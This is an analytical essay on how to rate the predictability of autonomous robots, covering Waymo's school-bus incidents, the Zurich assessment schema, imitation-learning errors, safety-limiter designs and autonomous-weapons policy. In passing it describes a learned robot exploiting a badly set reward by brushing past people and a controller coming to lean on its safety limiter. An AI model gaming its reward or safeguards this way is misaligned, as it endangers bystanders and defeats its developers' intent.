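Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the rate may still have fallen, because the period after the repair was much longer. About nine weeks passed between mid-September, when the August release reached most cars, and the end of the repair. Almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the new inquiry. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the first nine weeks and 25 in the following 50. The rate would have fallen from 1.7 a week to 0.5, even though most of the incidents came after the repair. The number of cars and the school holidays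 would also affect the comparison. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the actual rates because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential.

Waymo says that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but incidents can occur without a citation, as in the September case, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

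Waymo and its critics also disagree about how its cars compare with human drivers. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company's chief safety officer says he is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed repairs and roughly estimates that the cars may commit school bus violations ten times as often as human drivers. Both claims can be true, since one is about safety and the other about breaking the law. People break this law too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Neither comparison helps to decide whether the cars' behaviour was predicted, because that depends on what Waymo had said its cars would do.

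Koopman's more important question is how outsiders can verify a company's claim that it has fixed a fault. Waymo runs the cars, keeps the logs, finds the cause and writes the repair. A regulator could ask it to publish, with each explanation, the behaviour's rate per million miles before the repair and the rate it expects afterwards. Outsiders such as the school district, which has its own cameras, could then check the prediction.

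A company can also prevent behaviour that it has not yet explained. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. A pause at those hours would have prevented the behaviour whether the cause was the August release, a remote assistant's mistake or something nobody had found yet.

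## Should predictability weigh more the more machine learning is involved?

The Zurich schema gives predictability more weight when a robot's software comes from training than when people wrote it. Christen and colleagues state the rule, "The more machine learning is involved, the higher the weight", without explaining it. Hand-written software, however, could have produced the clash that sent Waymo's cars past school buses.

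The weight matters when a robot's ratings are mixed. Suppose the hospital robot is rated red on predictability and green on nearly everything else. A buyer who gives predictability little weight may accept the robot without much discussion, while one who gives it a lot of weight needs a good reason to go ahead.

### The case for the weight

The missing argument probably runs like this:

1. Data or a reward determine what a learned controller does, whereas people write the rules of a programmed one.
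2. Inspecting a learned controller therefore reveals less about what the robot will do.
3. So anyone who wants to predict the robot has to rely more on its past behaviour.
4. The record of whether it behaved as predicted should therefore count for more in the evaluation.

The third step assumes that past behaviour is good evidence. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, questions this in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). A system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later lead to a disastrous answer. For example, the hospital robot could have learned to recognise patients by their white gowns. It could then have a perfect record and still fail to recognise a patient in dark pyjamas.

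The fourth step has a gap. If testing is the main source of evidence about a learning robot, evaluators should demand more testing, but that doesn't mean they should give the result more weight. A robot that hits a patient's foot does the same harm whether it learned the faulty rule or a programmer wrote it.

A defender of the weight can close part of this gap by arguing that a higher weight on predictability compensates for checks that reveal little about learned controllers. Reviewers may find a mistake in a programmed robot by reading its code or checking its documentation. With a learned controller, the same mistake may show up only in the robot's behaviour. This defence seems reasonable, provided that learned controllers really are harder to predict.

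### Where the surprises come from

One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a controller was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Agia lists distribution shift, the open-ended variety of the real world and compounding errors as causes of poor performance in learned robot controllers. The dark pyjamas are a small example of distribution shift. A programmed robot can also meet situations its makers never considered, but an engineer can look up which rule will apply and work out what the robot will do.

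Another cause is a reward that doesn't express what the developer wanted. If the hospital robot loses 1 point for every second and 50 for touching anything, one touch counts as much as 50 seconds. If squeezing past a group of visitors is 20 seconds faster than waiting, the robot scores better by squeezing past, as long as it touches someone less than 40% of the time (20/50). A developer who noticed this might raise the penalty to 5,000. The robot would then score better by waiting for over an hour than by brushing against a curtain. A developer can work out these effects from such a short formula, but doing so soon becomes impractical when there are a dozen terms.

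Errors can also compound. A controller trained by imitation has seen the situations that human drivers got into. If it steers slightly wrong, it enters a situation that the drivers avoided, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that in situations the drivers met, the controller gives a wrong command with probability ε at each step, and that a trip has T steps. In the worst case the robot never recovers, so a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

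ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with εT².

A three-minute trip with five commands a second has 900 steps. If ε is one in 100,000 and the robot corrects every mistake at once, it spoils 0.009 steps per trip on average. If it never recovers, it spoils about four steps on average, or 450 times as many, and that average roughly quadruples when the trip is twice as long. Fewer than 1% of the three-minute trips go wrong even if the robot never recovers, but on those trips it is in situations that its training data don't cover, and nobody has good grounds for predicting what it will do.

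In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that the growth can be linear if developers let the trained robot drive, have people supply the right commands for the situations it gets into, and retrain it on these situations and commands. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra proved that even ordinary imitation need not get worse as the task gets longer. Their result requires a suitable training method, a class of controllers that is not too complex, and a total score that stays within a fixed range however long the task is.

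Robots' commands are continuous quantities, such as speeds and angles, which can make errors build up quickly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some tasks the error of a smooth, deterministic controller grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system naturally settles down after a disturbance. Planning several movements at once can avoid the problem, and so can using demonstrations that cover a wider spread of situations. A maker who reports that a controller agrees with human drivers at 99.999% of steps has therefore said little about whole trips, unless they also explain how the robot recovers from mistakes.

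### Small changes with large effects

Small changes can strongly affect learned controllers. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested controllers that follow spoken or written instructions and had done well on the simulated Libero tasks. They varied the camera's position, the robot's starting posture, the lighting, the background, the arrangement of objects, the sensor noise and the wording of the instruction. Moderate changes to the camera or the starting posture cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

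Changing the wording had surprisingly little effect, and further tests showed that this was because the controllers tended to ignore the instruction altogether. *LIBERO-PRO*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), found that success rates above 90% on the standard tasks could fall to 0% when the researchers changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. It also found that some controllers made the same grasping movement after the researchers had replaced the target with an unrelated object, or the instruction with meaningless text. Someone who had watched only the standard tests would have wrongly predicted that the robot would follow instructions.

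These were simulations, and the developers had trained the controllers on a narrow set of scenes, which encourages memorising. Fei and colleagues made a controller more robust by training it on more varied scenes. But physical robots showed the same weakness when Majumdar and colleagues raised or lowered a table by a few centimetres, and when Arkhangelskiy moved a camera and a container.

A programmed robot arm can also fail when someone moves its camera. If the camera shifts 5 cm sideways and nobody updates the settings, the arm will reach about 5 cm to the side of every object. An engineer can calculate that error in advance from the geometry, but the researchers had to run the trials to find out which changes mattered for the learned controllers.

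### Programmed robots can be surprising too

A critic can reply that complex hand-written programs also surprise their makers. In 1997 the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander kept restarting on Mars because a minor task in its hand-written software sometimes blocked an urgent one. Engineers reproduced the fault on a replica, identified the setting responsible and changed it from Earth.

The behaviour of programs that plan is especially hard to predict. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning. Suppose a programmed planner looks for the quickest order in which the hospital robot can make ten deliveries. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and nobody will have checked them all. The planner might send the robot to the maternity ward at three in the morning because the lifts are free then. This would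 surprise the night nurses even though every rule the planner follows is written down.

This objection weakens the case for giving predictability more weight when more machine learning is involved, but doesn't refute it. The argument needs only a difference of degree between programmed and learned behaviour. Engineers could trace the nightly visit to a rule and forbid it without changing anything else, whereas retraining a controller to remove one habit may create others. The objection is stronger against the grey rating, which removes predictability from the evaluation of a fully programmed robot, because a robot with a complicated planner should not get that rating.

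### How much of a robot is learned?

Christen and colleagues don't say how to measure how much machine learning is involved. They use a three-step scale for learning to help decide whether a machine falls under the schema, but this scale mainly reflects whether the robot can keep learning. A robot whose every movement comes from a frozen network therefore scores medium, the same as a robot that uses one only to read door signs.

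Counting lines of code doesn't help either. A robot may need only a few hundred lines to run a network with 50 million internal numbers, but 100,000 lines of ordinary software to handle the lifts and the battery. It would then count as almost entirely programmed, even though the network decides where it goes.

It is more useful to ask which of the stated bounds depend on a learned part. The hospital robot's minimum distance of 0.5 m from people depends heavily on learning, but its speed limit of 1 m/s hardly does if a programmed limiter enforces it. The evaluator can then demand extensive testing for the distance and much less for the speed, without needing a single figure for the whole robot.

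Some developers already limit what depends on machine learning. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI systems. All six were concerned that their systems might behave unpredictably. The development lead at a small healthcare software company said "we have even cut some functionalities" and that this had reduced the number of unexplained results. So far the company had been able to explain every faulty result. The lead also listed using machine learning more narrowly as one of the precautions. Another interviewee used the system only in confined spaces, and a third accepted a small chance of unpredictable behaviour.

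Six interviews are too few to show how common such cuts are, and most of the companies made software or gave advice rather than building robots. But the interviews suggest that if predictability counts for more when a robot relies on machine learning, makers may remove learned functions to reduce that weight. This is welcome if nobody needs the function, but harmful if the learned part did the job better than its replacement.

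### When the learned part performs better

Suppose a hand-written rule for finding people in the scanner data misses one person in 100, and a learned detector misses one in 1,000. The hospital would normally choose the learned detector, even if nobody can explain how it works. An evaluation that discouraged this choice would make the corridors more dangerous.

A high weight on predictability doesn't have to discourage the use of machine learning, because it also increases the credit for a green rating. A maker who states that a learned detector misses at most one person in 1,000, and confirms this in trials, has predicted its behaviour well.

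A detector with a low average miss rate can still miss one group of people often. If one person in 500 in the corridors uses crutches, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 overall may be missing half of the people on crutches and nobody else. The hand-written rule may miss ten times as many people but spread its misses evenly. So the hospital also needs to know whom the detector misses, which is a reason to take predictability seriously even when the learned detector misses fewer people on average.

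### When unpredictability is useful

Another objection is that predictability can help an opponent. If a security robot passes the back gate at ten past every hour, burglars can plan around it. As with Trusilo's drone swarms, the owner may want a robot that outsiders can't predict.

A programmer can keep burglars from predicting when a patrol robot will come by adding randomness. The robot could choose its next gate at random but visit every gate at least once every two hours, a rule its owner can rely on. Accidental surprises from a learned controller are much less useful, because the owner can't predict them either.

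An opponent may learn to predict the robot better than its owner can. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) warns that image recognition and similar systems are "brittle", fail in unpredictable ways and are open to manipulation by opponents. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines had to approach a detection system that engineers had trained on Marines walking about. All eight got through undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The advantage of being unpredictable to an opponent is therefore little reason to give predictability less weight when a robot uses machine learning.

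### Learning or likely harm?

Most people would care more about a surprise from a heavy machine than from a toy. Christen and colleagues take this view for several other criteria. Physical safeguards matter more the more moving parts and kinetic energy a robot has, and tests of its safety features matter more where it could do a lot of collateral damage. The weight for predictability depends only on machine learning, which produces odd results:

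| Robot | Weight by machine learning | Weight by possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200-gram toy with a learned controller | High | Low |
| Hospital robot with learned navigation | High | Medium |
| 13-tonne excavator, fully programmed | Low, or left out | High |
| 13-tonne excavator that learned to dig | High | High |

At 1 m/s, the toy has a kinetic energy of 0.1 joules. At the same speed, the hospital robot and its cart, which together weigh 200 kg, have 100 joules, a thousand times as much. The harm the robot could do also depends on who is nearby, and many patients fall easily.

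In *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice*, Trusilo and Burri (2021) planned to change the weights after using the schema on four real robots. They wanted to explore weights that better reflect the probability that an aspect of a system will cause inadvertent harm. Each criterion would then resemble an entry in a standard risk matrix, which combines the severity of a problem with its probability. They expected this to make evaluations easier to share with people who already use such matrices.

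This would correct the exaggerated concern about the toy, but the probability of harm is hard to estimate in the cases where it matters most. If a maker believes that surprises are very unlikely to hurt anyone, the criterion gets a low weight, and evaluators pay less attention to the tests that could show the maker to be wrong. The colours already take probability and harm into account, so putting probability into the weight would count it twice. Amber requires that the surprises were rare and had no serious consequences, and red applies when more are likely.

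It seems better to use the share of the work that depends on learned parts only to decide how much testing the hospital demands before it believes a prediction. How much a failed prediction counts should depend on the severity of the possible harm, which engineers can estimate from a robot's mass, speed, load and surroundings. Predictability then gets a high weight for the programmed excavator, and the toy doesn't need months of trials just because it learns.

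### Programmed limits around a learned controller

A maker can also argue that it hardly matters how unpredictable the learned controller is, because ordinary software around it keeps the whole robot within its bounds. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design of this kind, the simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that normally runs the machine and performs well, but that nobody can fully verify
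- a simple controller that performs less well, but that engineers have verified
- a switch that monitors the machine and hands over to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could no longer keep it safe.

Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

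For the hospital robot, the simple controller could just brake. The switch has to act early enough for the robot to stop before a person is within 0.5 m. If the robot travels at v metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows down by 1 m/s every second, it needs 0.2v + v²/2 metres to stop. It takes 0.2 + v seconds to do so, and meanwhile a person may be walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, a speed that safety standards for industrial machines commonly assume. The switch must therefore act at a distance of

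0.5 + 0.2v + v²/2 + 1.6 × (0.2 + v)

| Robot's speed | Robot's stopping distance | Distance the person walks | Distance at which the switch must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 1.1 m | 1.8 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m | 1.9 m | 3.1 m |

In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a robot moving at 1 m/s would have to stop for everyone it met. If the maker assumed that people don't walk straight at the robot, it could pass them more often, but the limit would hold only when people behave as assumed.

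The limit also depends on detecting the person. If the switch uses the same scanner and cameras as the learned controller, it will miss the same leg in plaster on a stool. A separate sensor at a different height would help, though engineers would still have to test how often it fails at the same time as the scanner and cameras.

Sha's design also assumes that a safe fallback exists. The hospital cart can usually stop safely, but if it stops in a doorway during a fire alarm, it blocks the way out. A two-legged robot may fall if it stops mid-stride, and stopping a car on a railway crossing is more dangerous than driving on.

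If the switch acts too often or at the wrong moments, people will be tempted to disable it, as Uber's developers did with their test car's emergency braking before the death in Tempe. A controller trained with the limiter on may learn to drive at full speed towards everything, since the limiter always brakes in time. It would then depend on a safeguard meant for emergencies.

Finally, programmed limits work only for behaviour that someone can describe in measurable quantities. They wouldn't stop a care robot from bringing the wrong pills. The EU's rule on defined tasks wouldn't stop it either if the task is "obey household orders".

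For the promises they do cover, such as a top speed, programmed limits can still justify less testing of the learned controller.

### A weight or a threshold?

However heavily predictability is weighted, a buyer can still decide that a robot's other advantages outweigh a red rating. If predictability is a threshold instead, a robot that falls short of it is unacceptable whatever else it does well.

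The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a predictability threshold for weapons. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first published in October 2025, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". Existing law already forbids weapons that soldiers can't reliably direct at a military target. According to the ICRC, this is a particular concern for weapons that work in opaque ways, for example because machine learning lets their functioning change after activation. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended ruling out unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to its *Autonomous weapons*.

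The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one whose user doesn't know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. It therefore wants commanders to make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. They can do this only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small, so the ICRC is in effect asking for stated bounds on those outcomes, not a prediction of each strike.

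The word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open. In August 2026, the UN and the ICRC counted a weapon as unpredictable if its operator can't foresee the effects of its force, whether the cause lies in its design or arises in use, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). That definition doesn't specify how often an operator may be wrong. By 2021, the chair of the UN's expert group had written in a summary, quoted in McFarland's *Reconciling Trust and Control*, that future measures could specify how predictable a weapon must be.

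Boothby expects states to set different thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses. He suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, most uses of force would need a high score and decisions about nuclear weapons might need a ten. No number of trials could establish a ten, because even 3,000 trials without a failure leave a failure rate of up to 0.1% possible. Requiring a ten, or absolute confidence, would in practice ban leaving the decision to a learned system.

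*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* opposes blanket conclusions of this kind. Combat dogs are opaque too, yet soldiers can find them highly reliable. A predictable weapon can also be dangerous. Anti-radiation missiles, which destroy radar stations, generally home in on the strongest radio source and can't distinguish civilian sources from military ones. If a commander fires one where both are present, it may foreseeably hit the wrong one, which the article calls "predictable misbehavior". A ban on unpredictable weapons would not prevent this. The ICRC's proposal tries to cover such cases with further limits on targets, places and situations, so the example is mainly an argument against relying on predictability alone.

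The United States has relied on a review process. In January 2023, its Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, to require realistic testing that shows a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. A weapon had to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or request further instructions. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials had to give approval before development and again before fielding. The directive set no numerical limit on how often a weapon could behave unexpectedly, and its testing requirements applied to programmed weapons as well as those that used machine learning.

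No binding international threshold exists. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, and those opposed included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead told its expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

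A hospital can set its own threshold without waiting for a treaty. It might accept only robots shown to come too close to people on at most one trip in 1,000, whether people wrote the software or a training program produced it. It could then still treat predictability in lesser matters, such as which corridor the robot takes, as one consideration among others.

### Trust without prediction

Roff and Danks question whether prediction is the right goal for the most capable machines. In a 2018 article that Trusilo and Burri summarise, they argue that people can't predict what a truly autonomous weapon will do in the complexity of a real conflict. Soldiers would instead need to trust it as they trust one another, based on an understanding of its values, beliefs and dispositions. For example, a soldier may not know which way a comrade will run under fire but can still be sure that the comrade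 won't leave the wounded behind.

That certainty is a prediction, although a less detailed one than a forecast of the comrade's path. It resembles a stated bound on what the comrade will never do. People learn a lot about a comrade from a few months together because they already know much about how human beings think and feel. They have no such background knowledge about a learned controller, so they would have to infer its dispositions mainly from its past behaviour, and those inferences could fail as soon as the situation changed.

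## What does the rating say about real robots, and where does it fail?

In July 2020 Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri used the Zurich schema to assess four real robots. All four were early prototypes, so there was little past behaviour to predict their next actions from. Burri had helped to write the schema, so the assessment was not an independent test of it, but it does show what evaluators can learn about a robot still under development.

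### Four robots at a Swiss exercise

The assessments took place during ARCHE, an exercise for Swiss disaster-relief robots. According to armasuisse's *The Swiss Drone and Robotics Centre (SDRC)*, the exercise is meant to assess how mature the technology is and how well it suits practical use. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* describes the site as a training ground for rescue teams, with collapsed buildings, fires, floods and uneven terrain.

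| Robot | Type | Task | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Four-legged robot | Exploring unmapped underground spaces | 29 |
| Mobula | Fixed-wing drone with a net gun | Intercepting other drones | 37 |
| Armano | 13-tonne excavator | Digging trenches and building walls | 29 |
| RAD Copter | Drone with four rotors | Searching buildings for radioactive material | 29 |

Trusilo and Burri first watched the robots and then interviewed the leader of each team, using the schema's core questions as a guide. Every robot scored high on at least one dimension of autonomy, so the schema applied to all of them. Only Mobula counted as designed to cause harm, so the eight extra criteria applied only to it. The other three could also hurt people if someone misused them, and Trusilo and Burri suggest that it may be worth applying all 37 criteria to every robot.

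A chart in the paper's appendix summarises the ratings. In the text, Trusilo and Burri discuss five of ANYmal's criteria:

- Appearance and cybersecurity: the team had not considered either, and nor had the other three teams. ANYmal's wireless link was open to hacking, but its team thought an attack unlikely in the competition for which it was preparing.
- Dual use: amber, because the team had not addressed military use, although ANYmal's design did not make it easy to add weapons.
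- Misuse prevention: red, because nothing in the design would stop an army from using ANYmal to look for enemy fighters underground.
- Emergent properties: a potential concern, because ANYmal works with other robots.

Predictability is not among the five. Trusilo and Burri also don't report how many trials each robot had completed or how often it had surprised its team, so readers can't check a predictability rating against the evidence for it.

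### Why ANYmal's teammates were the concern

ANYmal can adapt its behaviour to past experience during training, but it does not learn while operating, so its own learning can't change its behaviour during a mission. Other robots still can, because ANYmal explored with a group of walking and flying robots that merged their data. Trusilo and Burri expected new behaviour to emerge from this collaboration. They did not consider it a serious concern in a controlled competition, but thought it could have ethical implications in a real rescue.

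Suppose a flying robot looks into a side tunnel from the entrance and marks it as explored on the shared map. ANYmal reads the map and walks past, and neither robot finds the person lying behind a bend. ANYmal would have searched the tunnel if it had been alone, so no number of solo trials would reveal the problem.

The schema has a separate criterion for such cases, under which evaluators judge whether interaction between systems can produce "unexpected or emergent properties". They do this by checking whether developers have tested the robot with the other systems it will interact with in use.

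ANYmal's own behaviour still needs testing, even though its controller is frozen during operation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on autonomous software, Trusilo and Burri (2021) warn that cyber weapons may behave unpredictably even if they stop learning before anyone uses them. A robot in a team therefore needs solo trials for the predictability criterion and team trials for the emergent-properties criterion. The schema blurs this division because its amber and red ratings for predictability also refer to emergent behaviour. One evaluator might count the missed tunnel under both criteria, while another might count it under neither, assuming in each case that the other criterion covers it.

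### What interviews about a prototype can show

Interviews are a good way to discover what a team has overlooked. All four leaders said their teams would deal with matters such as cybersecurity later, and Trusilo and Burri found that the developers were not well placed to judge how armed forces might use their robots. Watching ANYmal walk through rubble would not have revealed either fact.

Interviews are much weaker evidence of how often a robot does something unpredicted. A team leader may have forgotten some surprises, never heard of others, or come to see them as obvious. Trusilo and Burri acknowledge that interviewees may fail to mention a property because they don't know it could matter. Evaluators can reduce these problems by asking for records of how many runs there have been with the current software, what the team predicted beforehand, and how often the prediction was wrong. These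 are more useful than the general impression that a question like "Has it ever surprised you?" invites.

Few prototypes will have enough runs to provide strong evidence of how predictable they are. ANYmal can operate for about an hour before it has to recharge. At an hour per mission, 3,000 missions would take 125 days of nonstop walking, not counting time for charging or repairs. A team that changes its robot every few weeks can't collect that much evidence about any one version. For most prototypes, nobody knows yet how predictable they are.

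Trusilo and Burri also ask when evaluators should assess a robot that is still changing. International law requires states to review a new weapon before they use it, and again if they modify it. No comparable rule sets a date for the ethical evaluation of a robot that isn't a weapon. An early assessment can still influence the design, but it may no longer describe the finished robot. Any colour ANYmal received in the July 2020 assessment applied to the robot as it was then, 14 months before its team won the competition in September 2021.

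The difficulty of getting access may also have affected which robots the evaluators saw. Trusilo and Burri report that developers of advanced security robots are reluctant to discuss the details, and that gaining access took a lot of time. The teams that agreed may have been more open about their problems than most.

### Three histories of the hospital robot

The colours can be misleading even when the records are perfect. Suppose three hospitals buy the same model of delivery robot with different software, and each asks an evaluator to rate how predictable its robot is.

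The first hospital has run 20 trials, and the robot stayed within its stated bounds every time. The second has recorded 3,000 trips without a breach. The third hospital's six robots have made 100,000 trips in 17 months with one version of the software. On two of those trips, a robot passed 0.4 m from a porter who was carrying a large mirror, which deflected the scanner's beam. The robots touched nobody. Engineers reproduced the error with a dummy and a mirror. Porters now cover mirrors with a blanket, and further trials with covered mirrors went well.

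| History | Colour | 95% upper limit on the breach rate | What that limit means at 1,000 trips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, no breach | Green | 13.9% | Up to 139 breaches a month |
| 3,000 trips, no breach | Green | 0.1% | Up to one breach a month |
| 100,000 trips, two harmless and explained breaches | Amber | 0.006% | Up to one breach every 16 months |

The amber robot has by far the strongest evidence. Its upper limit is about 2,200 times lower than the first green robot's and 16 times lower than the second's.

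The colours come out this way because longer testing gives a robot more chances to lose its green rating. A robot that breaches its bounds on one trip in 20 has a 36% chance of completing 20 trips without a breach, while one that breaches them on one trip in 50,000 has only a 14% chance of completing 100,000. The worse robot is therefore more likely to be rated green, and a maker who wants that rating has a reason to stop testing early.

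Christen and colleagues don't say how many trials count as the "extensive testing" that the criterion demands, so a defender of the schema could fairly reply that 20 are too few. Their general rules also allow amber when there is too much uncertainty for a credible rating. A careful evaluator could use this rule to rate the first robot amber, but then the robot with the weakest evidence would have the same colour as the one with the strongest.

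### Surprises that fit no colour

Amber is for surprises that were rare, harmless and well explained, and red for those that are likely to recur and hard to explain. Many combinations fit neither description:

| Unpredicted behaviour | Well explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and harmless | Amber | No colour |
| Rare and serious | No colour | No colour |
| Frequent and harmless | No colour | Red |
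| Frequent and serious | No colour | Red |

If the hospital robot hits a leg that a patient is resting on a stool, and engineers find out exactly why, the event is too serious for amber and too well explained for red. The death in Tempe is a real case of a serious event that was well explained. The robot might also turn a full circle once in an empty corridor, for no reason anyone can find. This is harmless and rare, but it can't be rated amber because amber requires an explanation.

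It is unclear whether a robot must meet all the conditions in the red description to be rated red. Christen and colleagues put "and/or" between the conditions for red in their criterion on ethical dilemmas, but not here. If one condition were enough, a robot that often surprised people would be rated red no matter how well they could explain its behaviour. The ratings for the leg on the stool and the circle in the corridor would still be unclear.

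Evaluators would probably still rate the collision red, which seems sensible. But two evaluators could easily disagree about how to rate the circle, and a buyer who saw only their colour ratings would think they had assessed different robots.

The schema's other criteria also fail to account for serious accidents that harm only individuals. The "risk of severe accidents" criterion concerns harm to society at large, so a robot can be green on it if its accidents affect only individuals, such as a patient whose leg it breaks.

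### Untested, updated and programmed robots

Taken literally, the description of green fits a machine-learning robot that has never been used or tested, because it has never behaved unexpectedly. The predictability criterion calls for testing but has no colour for a robot that hasn't been tested. Christen and colleagues avoid this problem elsewhere in the schema. A robot is red on emergent properties if its developers have not tested it with other systems, and red on its user interface if nobody has tested the interface.

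The green rating requires that a robot's behaviour has always been within prediction, which can be misleading after a software update. Suppose the second hospital's robot receives new software the day after its 3,000th trip. It keeps its green rating, although the new controller has made no trips. Christen and colleagues want evaluators to apply the whole schema again when a robot moves to a different setting, for example from the army to the police, but they don't mention new software.

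"Always" can also be too strict. If an early version of a robot once surprised its makers, no later version can strictly be rated green, even after a million trips without a breach. A maker could avoid this by selling the next version under a new name.

A robot without machine learning can't be rated green, because the definition of green begins with "Machine learning is applied". A 13-tonne excavator with only hand-written software that has dug for years exactly as predicted could be rated grey at best. An evaluator might give the same rating to a programmed excavator that nobody has tested.

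### Are the colours meant to settle anything?

Christen and colleagues could answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the colours only show how much a buyer has to justify and are not verdicts. On this view, an amber rating means the third hospital should explain its choice, which it can do in two minutes by describing the mirrors.

Trusilo and Burri's experience at ARCHE supports this defence. They found that talking to the developers uncovered ethical problems and made the teams more aware of them, and they consider this discussion a critical part of the assessment. For a prototype such as ANYmal, discussing underground warfare with the developers is probably more useful than calculating an exact breach rate.

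However, colours help a discussion only if they draw attention to the robots that most need questioning. In the three hospitals, the amber rating prompts questions about the robot people know most about, while the green rating suggests there is little to ask about a robot with 20 trials. Trusilo and Burri also plan to share evaluations as risk matrices, and a buyer who took no part in the discussion would learn only what is written in the matrix.

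Evaluators can't carry out a statistical study for each of the 29 criteria. But the predictability criterion already demands extensive testing, and a maker who has done that testing can easily report the number of trials.

### Repairing the rating

The most useful repair is to report the evidence next to the colour. For the third hospital, the entry could read:

*Software version 4, domain version 3, March 2025 to July 2026. Trips: 100,000. Breaches: two, both near misses. Explanation: tested and confirmed.*

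A buyer can use the date and version numbers to check whether the record belongs to the software now on sale. After an update, the evaluator starts a new entry and keeps the old one below it. If the evaluator deleted old entries, makers would lose their record with every update and might delay urgent security fixes.

The second repair is to rate frequency, severity and explanation separately. For frequency, the buyer first sets a tolerable rate. The robot is green if the trials show with 95% confidence that its rate is at or below that limit, red if they show that it is above, and amber if they show neither. An untested robot is therefore amber. The same rules apply to programmed robots, so the grey rating is unnecessary.

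Suppose the hospitals tolerate a breach of the distance limit on one trip in 1,000. A single breach in 20 trials would be enough for a red rating, because a robot that breached the limit at that rate would have only a 2% chance of doing so at least once in 20 trials. In 3,000 trips, a red rating would take seven breaches.

One limit on how often breaches occur can't cover every kind of harm. In 100,000 trips, a robot could breach its distance limit 80 times and still be rated green. This may be acceptable if the robot passes porters at 0.45 m, but not if it hits patients. The hospitals therefore need a stricter limit for serious events, such as one collision with a person in 100,000 trips.

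| | 20 trials | 3,000 trips | 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colour | Green | Green | Amber |
| Too close to a person on at most 1 trip in 1,000 | Amber | Green | Green |
| Collision on at most 1 trip in 100,000 | Amber | Amber | Amber |
| Worst event so far | None | None | Near miss |
| Explanation | Nothing to explain | Nothing to explain | Tested and confirmed |

The robot with 20 trials loses its green rating, and the one with 100,000 trips gains a green rating for keeping its distance. The second hospital's robot passes, but a single breach in its 3,000 trips would have made its rating amber.

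All three robots are rated amber for collisions. Even 100,000 trips without a collision show only that collisions happen on at most about one trip in 33,000. The third hospital would need 300,000 trips without a collision, which would take its six robots more than four years. It could instead reduce the risk with a design change, such as a soft bumper or a lower speed, and judge the evidence for that change separately.

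These repairs make the rating harder to read, because it becomes a row of colours instead of a single one, and people may argue about the limits. The figures still depend on honest records and realistic trials, but the entry names the version of the domain, so a buyer at least knows which conditions to ask about.

### Later work with the schema

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a later work by Trusilo and Burri, adapts the Zurich team's schema to autonomous software that has no body, such as a program that spreads through a network and selects its own targets. They drop the criteria on appearance, physical safeguards and environmental effects. Others, including those on lethality and on who is responsible, need a new interpretation. The criterion on emergent properties carries over unchanged, and they don't list predictability among the criteria that need modifying.

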